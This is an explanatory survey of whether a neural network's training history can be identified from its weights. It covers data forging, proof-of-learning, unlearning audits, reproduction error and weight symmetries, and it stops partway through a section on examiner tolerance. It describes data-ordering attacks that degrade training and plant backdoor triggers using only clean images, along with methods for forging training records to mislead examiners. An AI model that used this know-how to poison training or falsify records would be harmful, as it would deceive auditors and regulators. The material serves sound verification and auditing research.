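# Whether a model's training history can be identified from its final weights

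## What would it mean to identify a model's training history?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training starts from weights that are usually random, runs examples through the network, and adjusts the weights slightly after each small group of examples, often many thousands of times. The finished model is the resulting file of weights. Its training history is everything that produced that file: the starting weights, the data and their order, the settings, and any earlier model it builds on. The question is how much of this history someone can work out from the file.

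Several groups have practical reasons to want to know how a model was trained. A newspaper may want to show that a company trained a model on its articles. A person who withdraws consent under the "right to be forgotten" in European privacy law wants to know that a model no longer depends on their data. This case motivated *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021). Regulators want to check what developers declare. Researchers who compare two models need to be sure that they differ only in the respect under study. If states ever agreed to limit large training runs, their inspectors would have to find out how much computation was used to train a model.

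### How training produces weights

Training needs a measure of error, the loss, which is large when the network's output is far from the right one. For one batch, the small group of examples behind a single update, the computer works out how the loss would change if each weight rose a little. These rates of change, one per weight, make up the gradient. The update then moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets how far. For stochastic gradient descent, the basic method, Thudi and colleagues write the rule in a form equivalent to this:

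wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇L(wₜ, xᵢ)

Here wₜ stands for all the weights after t updates, x₁ to xₙ are the examples in the batch, ∇L(wₜ, xᵢ) is the gradient of the loss on example i, and η is the learning rate. A checkpoint is a copy of wₜ saved partway through training.

A model with a single weight w illustrates the rule. If the loss on an example x is ½(w − x)², the gradient is w − x and training pulls w towards the examples. When w starts at 0 and η = 0.5, the batch (2, 4) gives gradients of −2 and −4, which average −3, so w moves to 1.5. Only the average of the two examples affected the weight.

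### What a training history contains

Developers usually draw the starting values at random, using a seed, a number that lets them repeat the draw. The history also includes the training examples and their order, which can change the final weights. In the one-weight model, an update on the example 2 followed by one on 4 takes w from 0 to 1 and then to 2.5. In the reverse order, w goes to 2 and stays there. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, survey this effect in large networks, where update A followed by update B can also produce different weights than B followed by A. They also point out that most modern training methods, such as Adam, keep running averages of past gradients, so the next step depends on earlier batches as well as on the current weights. Those averages are part of the training history, but they are not included in the weights.

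The settings include the learning rate and its schedule, the batch size and, less obviously, the software. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) retrained Pythia-160M, a small open language model, with two versions of the same training software and what looked like the same settings. They later realised that the two versions lowered the learning rate on different schedules, and that the learning rates over the whole run added up to about 6% more in the newer version.

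The amount of computation used in training can be estimated from other parts of the history. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an open family of language models, uses the common estimate of six operations per weight per training token, where a token is a word or part of one. Pythia-160M was trained for 143,000 updates, each on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. That is about 300 billion tokens, which with 160 million weights gives about 2.9 × 10²⁰ operations. Anyone can count the weights in a model's file, but the file doesn't record the number of training tokens.

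The last part of a training history is the parent model, if there is one. In the narrow sense, called lineage, a parent is a model whose weights served as the starting values for another. But developers now also use models to write training text, to filter it and to grade answers. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) traced such dependencies through the public documents of four language model releases and found 1,060, in chains up to eight steps long. In several cases, the original developers had not known of them. According to the paper, many of these influences leave little or no trace in the weights. The count includes only documented dependencies.

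### Recovering, testing and ruling out

Identifying a model's training history can mean three different tasks. Recovery means working out the history from the weights without being given a candidate. Testing means checking whether one claimed history is consistent with the weights. Exclusion, the most demanding task, means showing that no other history, or at least none of a certain kind, could have led to the same weights.

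Suppose an outsider to the one-weight model sees the final value 1.5 and knows both the starting value and the learning rate. If a developer claims to have trained on the batch (2, 8), the outsider can tell that the claim is false, because that batch leads to 2.5. But claims of (2, 4), (1, 5) and (3, 3) would all pass. Testing has exposed a false claim, but recovery has yielded only the average of the batch, and exclusion has failed for every batch with that average. The outsider therefore can't tell from the weight whether the example 5 was used. Because different batches can produce the same weight, data forging is also possible, in which examples in a training record are replaced with others that yield nearly the same updates.

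Something similar has happened with real models. The PolyPythias are variants of Pythia-160M, made partly to separate the effects of starting values from those of data order. According to their descriptions, three had new starting values and the original's data order, and another three had the original's starting values and data orders that matched those of three further models. Tang and colleagues compared these descriptions with the released checkpoints and found that neither was fully accurate. In the first three, the checkpoint from before training had new values, but one step later the values were exact copies of the original's.

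Tang and colleagues checked the data order using the table that holds one row of a language model's weights for each token. Early in training, a row changes noticeably only if its token has appeared in a batch. Different orders leave different rare tokens untouched, so the set of untouched rows at each early checkpoint serves as a fingerprint of the order. The second trio's fingerprints did not match those of the models whose order they supposedly shared, or that of the original Pythia-160M. This was enough to reject the claimed order but not to identify the true one.

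The models in the first trio turned out to share both starting values and data order with the original, yet by the end of training they were about as far from it as models that had seen the data in another order. Tang and colleagues traced the early part of this divergence to Adam's running averages, which still included a gradient from before the starting values changed. A description of the run could therefore have given the right seed and data order and still been incomplete.

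### What the outsider holds

Tang and colleagues could make these checks because they had checkpoints from the first steps of training. By the end of a run, nearly every token has appeared and the fingerprint is gone. An outsider's options depend heavily on what they have access to, and it helps to distinguish three cases.

Someone with only the final weights has no claim to test and must try to infer the training history from them. This is close to the usual position with "open-weight" models, which anyone may download. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 model entries, each a release or a group of variants, against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. The 27 open-weight entries met about 5 criteria on average and never more than 10. None gave access to the training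 code or enough information for an outsider to assemble the same data. Disclosure is not clearly improving either. In 24 comparisons between successive releases of a model family, the score fell 11 times and rose 6 times.

An outsider may instead have the weights and a claimed history, for example from a technical report or a statement in court. The outsider can test the claim, but only as far as it is specific. A report that names "web text" as a source gives them almost nothing to compute with.

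The outsider with the most information has a full training record, meaning the checkpoints, batches and settings that the developer logged during the run. Thudi and colleagues describe such a log as a series of entries, each with the weights at some step, the batch used there and the update rule in force. An examiner can use the log for re-execution, which means recomputing a recorded step to see whether it leads to the next recorded checkpoint. The most open developers now publish much of what such a record would contain. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on the model of that name, lists all the training datasets for download, along with the code and a checkpoint for each stage of post-training, the refinement that follows pretraining. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces a similar release with checkpoints from every major stage, but in both cases the stage checkpoints don't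 record the updates between them.

### When two models count as the same

Whether a claimed history "reproduces" a model depends on what counts as the same model. The strictest standard requires two weight files to match in every bit, which is attainable on a small scale. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization*, trained a network of 1.83 million weights to classify heart rhythms and removed three sources of randomness: the random starting values, the random order of batches, and GPU operations whose results can vary slightly between runs. Independent runs on the same hardware then produced files with identical digital fingerprints. With ordinary random starting values, 20 runs of the same code agreed fairly well overall but differed sharply on rare conditions. For one arrhythmia with 14 test cases, the models' scores for distinguishing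 patients who had it from those who didn't ranged from 0.766 to 0.969, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Repeating a training step on a different machine usually doesn't produce weights that match in every bit. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and processors differ in the order they use. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites guidance for PyTorch, a widely used software library for training networks, that careful settings make training repeatable on one platform and one release, but in general not across processor types or software versions. The small difference that appears when someone honestly recomputes a training step is called the reproduction error. An examiner therefore accepts a recorded step if the recomputed weights lie within some distance ε, called the tolerance, of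 the recorded ones. Thudi and colleagues don't specify how large the tolerance should be, and expect it to vary from case to case.

A tolerance suits a single step better than a whole run, because small errors build up. Tang and colleagues repeated the original Pythia-160M run with the same seeds and software version, but on 8 processors instead of 32. They then measured how readily training on number sequences passed a preference for an animal from one model to the other. This transfer works best between copies of the same model. By this measure, the rerun and the original were only about as close as models that share starting values but saw the data in different orders.

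Two models can also have quite different weights and behave exactly alike. The simplest cause is the permutation of neurons. A hidden layer consists of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes it through a fixed function σ and sends the result onward with an outgoing weight. Take a network with two hidden neurons that computes

3·σ(2x) + 5·σ(x − 1)

and let the two neurons trade places, each taking its incoming and outgoing weights along. The output is now 5·σ(x − 1) + 3·σ(2x), the same sum for every x, but the numbers stand in different places in the file. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states the identity for a layer of any width. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 1,000! orderings, a number of 2,568 digits, and a comparison of two files weight by weight may put two such versions of one network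 far apart.

Rescaling, like reordering, can change a network's weights without changing its output. If a neuron uses the common ReLU function, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero, doubling everything that enters the neuron and halving what leaves it keeps the output the same. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes similar output-preserving changes in transformers, the design behind current language models. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups possible weight settings into classes, each containing all the settings that compute the same function.

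Mathematicians call a network's weights "identifiable" if the network's behaviour determines them, whereas identifying a training history starts with the weights already known. *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2025) shows that the weights of multilayer networks are generally not identifiable in the mathematical sense, since reordering the neurons changes the weights but not the behaviour. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that nearly every ReLU architecture nonetheless has a whole region of weight settings that the behaviour determines, apart from reordering and rescaling.

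Differences in weights that don't affect a model's behaviour can still carry information about its training. Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, studied very simple recurrent networks, which process a signal over time. Four quantities computed from the weights determine such a network's output. Six others don't affect the output but influence how the network learns next, so two networks that behaved identically diverged as soon as training resumed. Ger and Barak also trained one network on task A, then on task B, then on A again. Under plain gradient descent, all ten quantities returned exactly to their earlier values, leaving no trace of the training on B. When they added random errors to the training targets, the six quantities that don't affect the output drifted from their earlier values, while the outputs stayed almost the same.

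## Can different data, or the same data in another order, produce the same weights?

Some different training histories must produce exactly the same weights, because there are more possible histories than possible weight files. For example, a model with a billion 16-bit weights has a file of 1.6 × 10¹⁰ bits. If everything about the training run is fixed except the order of its billion examples, specifying one order takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁰ bits. There are therefore far more possible orders than possible files, so at least two orders must produce the same file.

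This count is slightly too high, because swapping examples within a batch doesn't change the average gradient. With batches of 1,000 examples, specifying one of the distinct orders still takes 2.0 × 10¹⁰ bits. With batches of a million, it takes only 1.0 × 10¹⁰, and the argument from order alone fails. But developers also choose the data, which adds far more possibilities. The weights of Pythia-160M take up about 2.6 billion bits at 16 bits each, while its training data ran to about 300 billion tokens. Even if each token had only two possible values, specifying the text would take over a hundred times as many bits as the weights.

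The arithmetic is different for a single update. One Pythia batch has about 2.1 million tokens. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, it holds at most 33 million bits, far fewer than the 2.6 billion in the weights. Every possible batch could therefore produce a different update from the same checkpoint. If so, two runs that start with the same weights, train on different data and end with the same weights must diverge at some step and later return to identical weights.

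The counting argument also doesn't show whether a second history is plausible or whether anyone could find it. A company accused of training on a novel would gain little by showing that some unknown string of gibberish would have produced the same weights.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, which is 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. Infinitely many files share each fingerprint, but finding two of them is so hard in practice that people rely on fingerprints to check that a file hasn't changed. If training were similar, the weights would be good evidence for a claimed history even though many histories could produce them. Proof-of-learning is a scheme in which a developer keeps a training record as evidence of having done the work. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of Formally (Dis)Proving Robustness in Proof-of-Learning* (Fang,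 Jia and colleagues, 2022), its inventors thought that computing gradients might play a role similar to that of a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse.

The comparison with hash functions is imperfect, though, because two training histories that produce nearly the same weights should be much easier to find than two files with the same hash. Cryptographers design hash functions so that the slightest change to a file produces a very different hash, and checking a hash requires an exact match. Training works with averages, similar examples tend to give similar updates, and an examiner has to allow for some reproduction error.

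### A model with one weight

Different datasets can produce the same weight in the one-weight model from the previous section, where the gradient for a target y is w − y. If every update uses the whole dataset as one batch, the datasets {1, 3} and {2, 2} both have an average gradient of w − 2 at every value of w. For any shared starting weight and learning rate, training on either dataset therefore gives the same weight after every step, so even someone with all the checkpoints couldn't tell which dataset the developer used.

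When each update uses a single example, this match disappears. With w starting at 0 and a learning rate of 0.5, each update moves w halfway to the target:

| Targets, in order | w after one step | w after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| 3, 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 2, 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 5, 1 | 2.5 | 1.75 |

The first three runs all end at different weights. But training on targets 5 and then 1 ends at 1.75, the same weight as training on 1 and then 3. So does any pair in which the first target plus twice the second equals 7. These runs start and end at the same weight but have different weights after the first step, so we could distinguish them using a checkpoint from that point, but not from the final weight alone.

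In this model, the effect of early examples also shrinks as training continues. Suppose two runs differ only in their first example, which leaves their weights 1 apart. Every later step halves the gap, so after 20 more steps it is about a millionth. Neighbouring 16-bit numbers near 2 are at least about a thousandth apart, so two files that store the weights in 16 bits will almost certainly contain the same number.

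In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove a general version for losses that are strongly convex, which means roughly bowl-shaped. They consider replacing an example everywhere it occurs in the run with one whose gradient initially differs by δ. If the steps are small enough and the two gradients stay close enough at later steps that use them, the final weights differ by less than δ. The two examples can be very different, since only their gradients have to be close.

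When a loss isn't bowl-shaped, as in large neural networks, a small change can grow during training. Dixit and colleagues also constructed a loss for one weight with two valleys, near −2 and 2, and started training at 0.0001, almost exactly on the ridge between them. Twenty updates took the weight to −2. When they changed only the first example, from −0.5 to 0.2, the weight went to 2 instead. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) finds that the training path of real networks is highly sensitive to small changes in the starting weights. It also cites earlier work in which lower learning rates, larger batches and a gradual warm-up of the learning rate made training more stable. So whether two slightly different histories end in nearly the same weights depends partly on these training settings.

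### How much the order can change

Order matters because each batch's gradient depends on the weights that earlier batches left behind. Suppose that batch A comes first and batch B second. Write g_A and g_B for their gradients at the starting weights w₀, and H_B for the rate at which B's gradient changes as the weights change. After both updates, the weights are approximately

w₂ ≈ w₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η² H_B g_A

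The middle term is the same in either order, but the last term becomes η² H_A g_B if B goes first. In the one-weight model, H is always 1 and the formula is exact. For the targets 1 and 3, the middle term adds 2. The last term subtracts 0.25 when 1 comes first and 0.75 when 3 comes first, giving the 1.75 and 1.25 in the table.

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) gives the same expansion for a whole epoch, or one pass through the data. The expansion has one such term for every pair of batches. Each term is small when the learning rate is small, but an epoch of 1,000 batches has almost half a million pairs.

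They then tested how much accuracy would fall if the data order was chosen to disrupt training. An image classifier that normally reached 90.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, reached only 78% to 80% when they rearranged whole batches by their expected difficulty for the model. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, accuracy fell from 75.6% to between 51% and 54%. For a classifier of news articles, rearranging the batches made almost no difference.

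Regrouping the examples into new batches did more harm. On CIFAR-10, the models reached their best accuracy, between 26% and 31%, in the first epoch, before the attacker began regrouping the data. After that, they did little better than guessing. In all these runs, the models trained on genuine, unaltered examples. The experiment shows how much order can change a model, but not how much it usually does, because developers normally shuffle their data.

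Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to the question of different data, because it produced similar behaviour from two different kinds of training data. Attackers can plant a hidden trigger in an image classifier by adding altered images to the training data, and in this experiment the trigger worked 99% of the time. Shumailov and colleagues also planted a trigger with ordinary images alone, by using batches whose updates resembled those that altered images would have caused. That trigger worked 91% of the time on average when the attacker had access to the model and 68% when the attacker didn't, with large variation between runs.

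### Datasets that can stand in for each other

An exact copy from another source is a trivial substitute for a training example. If two newspapers print the same agency report word for word, training on either copy produces exactly the same weights, so no test of the weights can establish which newspaper the text came from. Near-duplicates produce almost the same weights, as long as small changes to an example change the gradient only slightly.

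Thudi and colleagues used this idea to define forgeability for whole datasets. They call a training record valid if every recomputed step lands within the tolerance ε of the next recorded checkpoint. A dataset D′ "forges" another dataset D if, in every error-free record of training on D from given starting weights, one can replace the batches with batches from D′, keep all the checkpoints, and still have a valid record. If D also forges D′, the two datasets are forgeable.

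In the one-weight model, the datasets {1, 3} and {2, 2} are forgeable with zero tolerance when each update uses the whole dataset, but only with a tolerance of at least 0.5 when each update uses one example. Training on 1 and then 3 produces a record with the weights 0, 0.5 and 1.75. If someone claims that the data were 2 and 2, an examiner who recomputes each step from the previous recorded weight gets 1 instead of 0.5, and 1.25 instead of 1.75. The claim passes if the examiner tolerates these errors of 0.5, although training on 2 and 2 would have ended at 1.5.

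Thudi and colleagues prove that, with zero tolerance, two datasets are forgeable exactly when they can produce the same sequences of weights. In that case, if D can stand in for D′ and D′ for D″, then D can stand in for D″. This does not necessarily hold with a positive tolerance, because the errors can add up.

The full definition covers every record that training on D could have produced, but a developer facing an accusation has to account for only one. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, therefore use a simpler version of the definition, in which each batch in one model's record must have a substitute in D′.

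### The large-batch theorem

Thudi and colleagues also prove that substitutes become almost certain as batches grow. They assume that someone draws D and D′ independently from the same source. At any given checkpoint, each possible example would lead to somewhat different updated weights. Let μ be the average of these results and σ² their variance, added up over all the weights. Averaging over a batch of b examples divides the variance by b. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can be far from its average, then shows that a batch's result lies ε or more from μ with probability at most

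q = σ²/(bε²)

If a batch from D and a batch from D′ both give results within ε of μ, those results are within 2ε of each other. The batch from D is close enough with probability at least 1 − q. If D′ has n batches, at least one of them is close enough with probability at least 1 − qⁿ. For records of up to m steps, and α records in all, the probability that D′ forges D with tolerance 2ε is at least

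[(1 − q)(1 − qⁿ)]^(mα)

As b grows without limit, q goes to zero and the probability goes to 1 for any tolerance above zero. Each batch then gives almost exactly the average update for the whole source, so it hardly matters which examples are in it. Thudi and colleagues compare such a run to "a very average training run" that reveals little about particular examples.

In practice, the guarantee is weak. Suppose that σ² = 1, ε = 0.01, the run has 1,000 steps, D′ has at least a few batches to choose from and there is only one record to account for. To guarantee a probability of 90%, q must be at most about 0.000105, which requires batches of about 95 million examples. A Pythia batch has 1,024 sequences. With that many examples per batch, q is about 10 and the bound guarantees nothing.

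The full definition covers every possible record, so it is much harder to satisfy. If D has 1,000 batches and training uses each once, the batches can be arranged in 1,000! orders, and the necessary batch size grows roughly in proportion to the number of possible orders.

The figure of 95 million depends heavily on σ², the variance of the updated weights, which scales with the square of the learning rate. If the gradients have a variance of 1 and the learning rate is 0.01, σ² is 0.0001, and batches of about 9,500 are enough. But halving ε still makes the necessary batch four times as large. The proof also simplifies by multiplying the probabilities for the separate steps as if they were independent, although each checkpoint depends on the batches before it.

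The theorem is also limited to datasets that come from the same source. It makes it plausible that one random sample of English web pages could replace another in training, but gives no reason to think that chess games could replace web pages. Swapping samples in this way would make it impossible to determine which examples the developer drew from that source, which is what matters to someone who wants one document deleted.

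In an experiment, Thudi and colleagues found much closer matches than their theorem guarantees. They trained LeNet-5, a small early image classifier, on MNIST, which contains 60,000 handwritten digits, with a learning rate of 0.01. For randomly chosen images and checkpoints, they looked for batches that did not contain the image but led to nearly the same next checkpoint. With batches of 1,000 images, the distance between the recorded and recomputed weights was about 10⁻⁶ in all 100 trials, not counting any hardware error. Larger batches reduced this distance considerably, consistent with the theorem, while having more images to choose from helped only slightly. Even when the substitutes came from a random set of only 1,000 images, the distance stayed below 10⁻⁴.

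This is good evidence that near-substitutes exist for single updates of a small network on very uniform data. The experiment didn't test whether an error of 10⁻⁶ is small enough to pass as reproduction error, and it didn't include a language model.

### Examples without a substitute

Unusual examples are harder to replace. Kong and colleagues prove this for logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each input feature by a weight and turns the sum into a probability. The gradient for an example is the prediction error times the example's features. If a spam filter has one weight per word and only one training message contains "zeugma", no other message can change the weight for that word, so none can reproduce that message's update. More generally, the theorem applies when one example lies outside a subspace that contains all the others. The mismatch between its gradient and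 any gradient from the other examples is then at least its prediction error times its distance from the subspace.

Their theorem covers updates on one example at a time, but the same reasoning applies to batches, since an update averaged over messages without "zeugma" also leaves that weight unchanged. However, in a batch of 1,000, the unusual message contributes only a thousandth of the update, so the mismatch shrinks accordingly and may fall below the tolerance.

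More weights also make exact matches harder, because each weight adds a condition that the substitute has to meet. Suppose a model predicts wx, with the loss ½(wx − y)² and w = 1. For the example x = 2, y = 0, the prediction error is 2 and the gradient is 2 × 2 = 4. For x = 4, y = 3, the error is 1 and the gradient is 1 × 4 = 4, so both examples produce the same update. If the model also has a second weight c, starting at 0, it predicts wx + c. The gradient for c equals the prediction error, which is 2 for the first example and 1 for the second, so the two examples no longer produce the same update.

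Dixit and colleagues show that in linear regression with an added constant, no two individual examples give exactly the same gradient unless that gradient is zero. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) proves the corresponding result for fully connected classifiers, in which every neuron takes input from all the neurons in the previous layer.

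For batches of several examples, exact matches can exist, because examples can make up for one another as 1 and 3 do for 2 and 2. Suliman and colleagues prove that a batch has infinitely many exact substitutes if

d·b > d₁·(d + b)

where d is the number of input features, b the batch size and d₁ the number of neurons in the first hidden layer. For 32 MNIST images of 784 pixels each and a layer of 8 neurons, the left side is 25,088 and the right side 6,528, so substitutes exist. With 100 neurons, the right side is 81,600 and the theorem no longer applies. The condition can hold only if the batch has more examples than the first layer has neurons.

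Even then, most of these substitutes may not be images, because the proof allows pixels to take any numerical value, whereas a real image file has whole numbers from 0 to 255. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient way to find a substitute that meets this requirement, and conjecture that none may exist even for simple models such as logistic regression. They also report that Baluta and colleagues examined the models and datasets from the earlier forging experiments and found that the existing methods could not produce an exact match in any of them.

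Dixit and colleagues proved upper limits on how common substitutes are among all possible examples. For linear regression, the share of possible examples whose gradient is within a small ε of a given gradient is at most proportional to εᵈ, where d is again the number of features. For an image of 784 pixels, halving ε reduces this limit by a factor of about 10²³⁶. They proved weaker limits for more general models and for batches, and concluded that random sampling will almost never produce a substitute.

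This seems to contradict the finding by Thudi and colleagues that near-substitutes are fairly easy to find among ordinary images. But they accepted a fixed error and averaged over large batches, whereas the bounds of Dixit and colleagues become severe as the tolerance approaches zero. A small share of the space is also weak evidence that substitutes are rare among real images, because recognisable images themselves take up a tiny share of all possible pixel patterns. The probability results assume that the data aren't too heavily concentrated in thin slices of the space, but real images may well be. Together, the results suggest that approximate substitutes for common examples in large batches are easy to find, and that exact ones are rare and hard to construct.

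### Another path to the same weights

In all of Thudi and colleagues' results, the substitute record keeps every true checkpoint. Each substitute batch only has to account for one known step, and the next step starts again from the true weights. Nobody trains a model on the substitute data from beginning to end. Only someone with the true checkpoints, usually the developer, can therefore use the result.

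Kong and colleagues also retrained models on the substitute batches. In one MNIST experiment, a run had 2,000 updates on 10,000 images. Each image appeared in 20 batches, so leaving one out required substitutes for only those 20. The retrained models ended up very close to the originals, though the distance grew when one set of substitutes left out ten images at once. These runs had the same starting weights as the originals and the same data at nearly every step, so they show that similar training paths can stay close, but not that a quite different path can lead to the same weights.

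Such paths can certainly exist. In the one-weight model, training on 5 and then 1 gave the same final weight as training on 1 and then 3, but passed through a different checkpoint. Ger and Barak's small recurrent networks could also return to their earlier state after a detour through a second task. By the count at the start of this section, a large model must have many pairs of training histories that end at the same weights. The histories in each pair diverge and meet again unless their different batches happen to give identical updates. It remains unknown whether anyone can find such a path for a real network, and how much computation that would take.

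Fang and colleagues explain why nobody knows whether a false training record can be produced with less computation than honest training. They consider someone who has the final weights and the training data, but not the starting values, the order of the data or the checkpoints. This person wants a valid training record that ends in exactly those weights. If the loss were bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, any run that continued long enough would arrive at the same weights. But the loss of a deep network has many low points, and different runs end in different ones. There is no theory of whether knowing one of these points in advance makes it easier to find a new path to it. Fang and colleagues could find neither a proof that it doesn't, which would rule out producing false records with less computation, nor a method that uses this knowledge to do so.

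They could prove only what properties a method would need to reach the weights with less computation than honest training. One result concerns a person who repeats honest training in the hope that a run will happen to take much less computation than usual. If the computation per run has a standard deviation of 10% of its average, the person would need at least 27 runs for a two-in-three chance of one that took half the average, even on the implausible assumption that every run ended in the right weights. This rules out relying on luck but leaves open whether a more efficient algorithm exists.

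Their experiments suggest that the problem is hard. They trained networks several times with the same design, data and training method, changing only the random starting values and the random order of the data. For ResNet-20, an image classifier, the straight-line distance between the weights from two runs was about 71, while the weights of one such network had a length of only about 55. For the larger ResNet-50, the figures were 58 and 45. In both cases the distance was about 1.3 times the length, close to the 1.4 times expected for two sets of weights of equal length that are unrelated and at right angles. Some of the distance may come from neurons that do the same job in different positions, but that doesn't help someone who has to reproduce a particular file.

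Separately trained networks are much more alike in behaviour than in weights. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) finds that the predictions of networks with different starting weights follow very similar paths during training. Their weights also end up closer together when the runs share an early phase. *Deep Model Merging* (2024), a survey of methods for combining trained networks, reports that training is unstable at first but soon settles. After that, copies of a network that see the data in different orders end in the same basin, a connected region of low loss. These copies can still have different weights, because a basin contains a great many sets of weights.

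Fang and colleagues also tried to steer a new run towards the weights of an existing network, and first checked whether choosing suitable training images could do it. No update on a single image brought the new network closer to the target, either at fresh starting weights or after 200 epochs of training. This suggests that choosing images won't work, but it doesn't quite rule out batches, because the sideways parts of several updates could cancel and leave a small movement towards the target.

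Artificial training data didn't work either, because lowering the training loss tended to conflict with approaching the target. A specially designed update rule steadily reduced the distance to the target, but the distance was still far from zero after 200 epochs, the length of an honest run. Fang and colleagues believe that no workable method currently exists for deep networks, but acknowledge that other attempts might succeed.

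In later work on data forging, Suliman and colleagues look for substitute data at single recorded steps, and Dixit and colleagues look for examples that keep the whole run close to its original path. Neither paper gives a method for reaching given weights by a separate route, or proves that none exists. For now, a developer with the full training record could offer a false history much more easily than someone who has only the final weights.

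## Would an examiner notice that the data in a training record had been replaced?

A developer who replaces data in a training record but keeps the true checkpoints creates a small mismatch at every altered step. Honest records also show some mismatch because of reproduction error. An examiner will therefore notice the replacement only if its mismatch is clearly larger than an honest record would be expected to show, as it usually is in small networks.

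### Why honest recomputation is inexact

Reproduction error arises because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts from the left, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding the last number gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

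Even 64-bit numbers, which have about 16 digits, have this problem. *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (Baluta, 2023) gives the example of 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/4, where the result depends on which pair the computer adds first. The difference is only about 10⁻¹⁶, but training consists largely of long sums. When Baluta added the gradients of 1,024 examples in 1,000 random orders, every order gave a different total, with differences from about 10⁻¹⁷ to 10⁻¹².

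The order of addition can change between runs without anyone intending it. Graphics chips, which do most of the computing in training, have several routines for the same operation, and these add numbers in different orders. Training software often measures the routines' speed just before it starts and picks the fastest. Which one is fastest can depend on the network, the chip, the software version and what else the machine is doing. Developers can switch this auto-tuning off, which fixes the order on one type of chip, but a different chip may not have the same routines.

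### How large the errors are

Suliman and colleagues began with two image classifiers from earlier work on data forging: LeNet, with about 61,700 weights, trained on MNIST, and VGGmini, with 5.7 million, trained on CIFAR-10. For the version published in 2025, they added a tiny network for census data and a transformer with 657,758 weights that classifies film reviews. They saved every checkpoint of each run, then recomputed each step ten times from the saved checkpoint before it. They measured error as the straight-line distance between the recorded and recomputed weights, and reported the largest distance.

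With ordinary 32-bit numbers, the largest reproduction errors were between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶. Batch size and the number of weights made little difference. For LeNet with batches of 100, Suliman and colleagues measured an error of about 10⁻⁸ when they recomputed the run on the same type of chip and 10⁻⁷ between two types, an RTX 4090 and a Tesla V100. Without auto-tuning, the error on the same chip fell to exactly zero, but the error between chips rose to 10⁻⁶. Turning off auto-tuning, which lets developers repeat their own runs exactly, may therefore make reproduction slightly less accurate for an examiner with different hardware.

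They then measured the mismatch from replaced data, using the earlier forging papers' methods, which draw substitutes from the rest of the dataset. When every example in a batch was replaced, the errors were roughly 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹, and for every model they were at least 10,000 times the largest reproduction error. An examiner with a sensible tolerance would reject such a record.

Replacing a single example in a large batch gave less consistent results, with mismatches ranging from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the reproduction error. The size of the mismatch depended on the model's loss on the example. An example with a low loss has a small gradient, so replacing it with another small-gradient example is hard to detect. The mismatch was larger early in training, when losses are high.

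This makes it harder to remove an example from the whole record. In a run of 20 epochs, the example appears 20 times, and the developer needs a good substitute each time, including in the first epoch. An examiner who recomputes all the steps has to catch only one bad match.

The gap between honest and false records is narrower in 16-bit training, which developers use because it is faster. Of the two common 16-bit formats, float16 keeps more digits and bfloat16 covers a wider range of sizes. Suliman and colleagues found these largest reproduction errors:

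| Model | Weights | float16 | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census network | 1,601 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| LeNet | 61,706 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Review transformer | 657,758 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | not reported |
| VGGmini | 5,742,986 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

In bfloat16, replacing a whole batch still produced errors about 100 times as large as the reproduction error. But replacing only one example in a batch of 100 produced errors that were sometimes no larger than the reproduction error and sometimes about ten times as large, so an examiner couldn't reliably detect the replacement.

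In the earlier forging experiments, the substitutes that Thudi and colleagues found for batches of 1,000 MNIST images produced weights that differed from the recorded ones by about 10⁻⁶. That is about 100 times LeNet's reproduction error on a single type of chip, but about the same as the error that Suliman and colleagues measured between two types of chip with auto-tuning off. Whether an examiner would accept such a record therefore depends on the examiner's hardware and how much error they tolerate.

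### The dispute over the tolerance

Baluta argues that the examiner should reject a record with any error, because training is deterministic given the same seeds, software and hardware, so an honest record should match in every bit. Suliman and colleagues measured zero error on the same chip once they had switched off auto-tuning, which supports the premise. All the forging methods so far fail this standard, because none produces an exact match.

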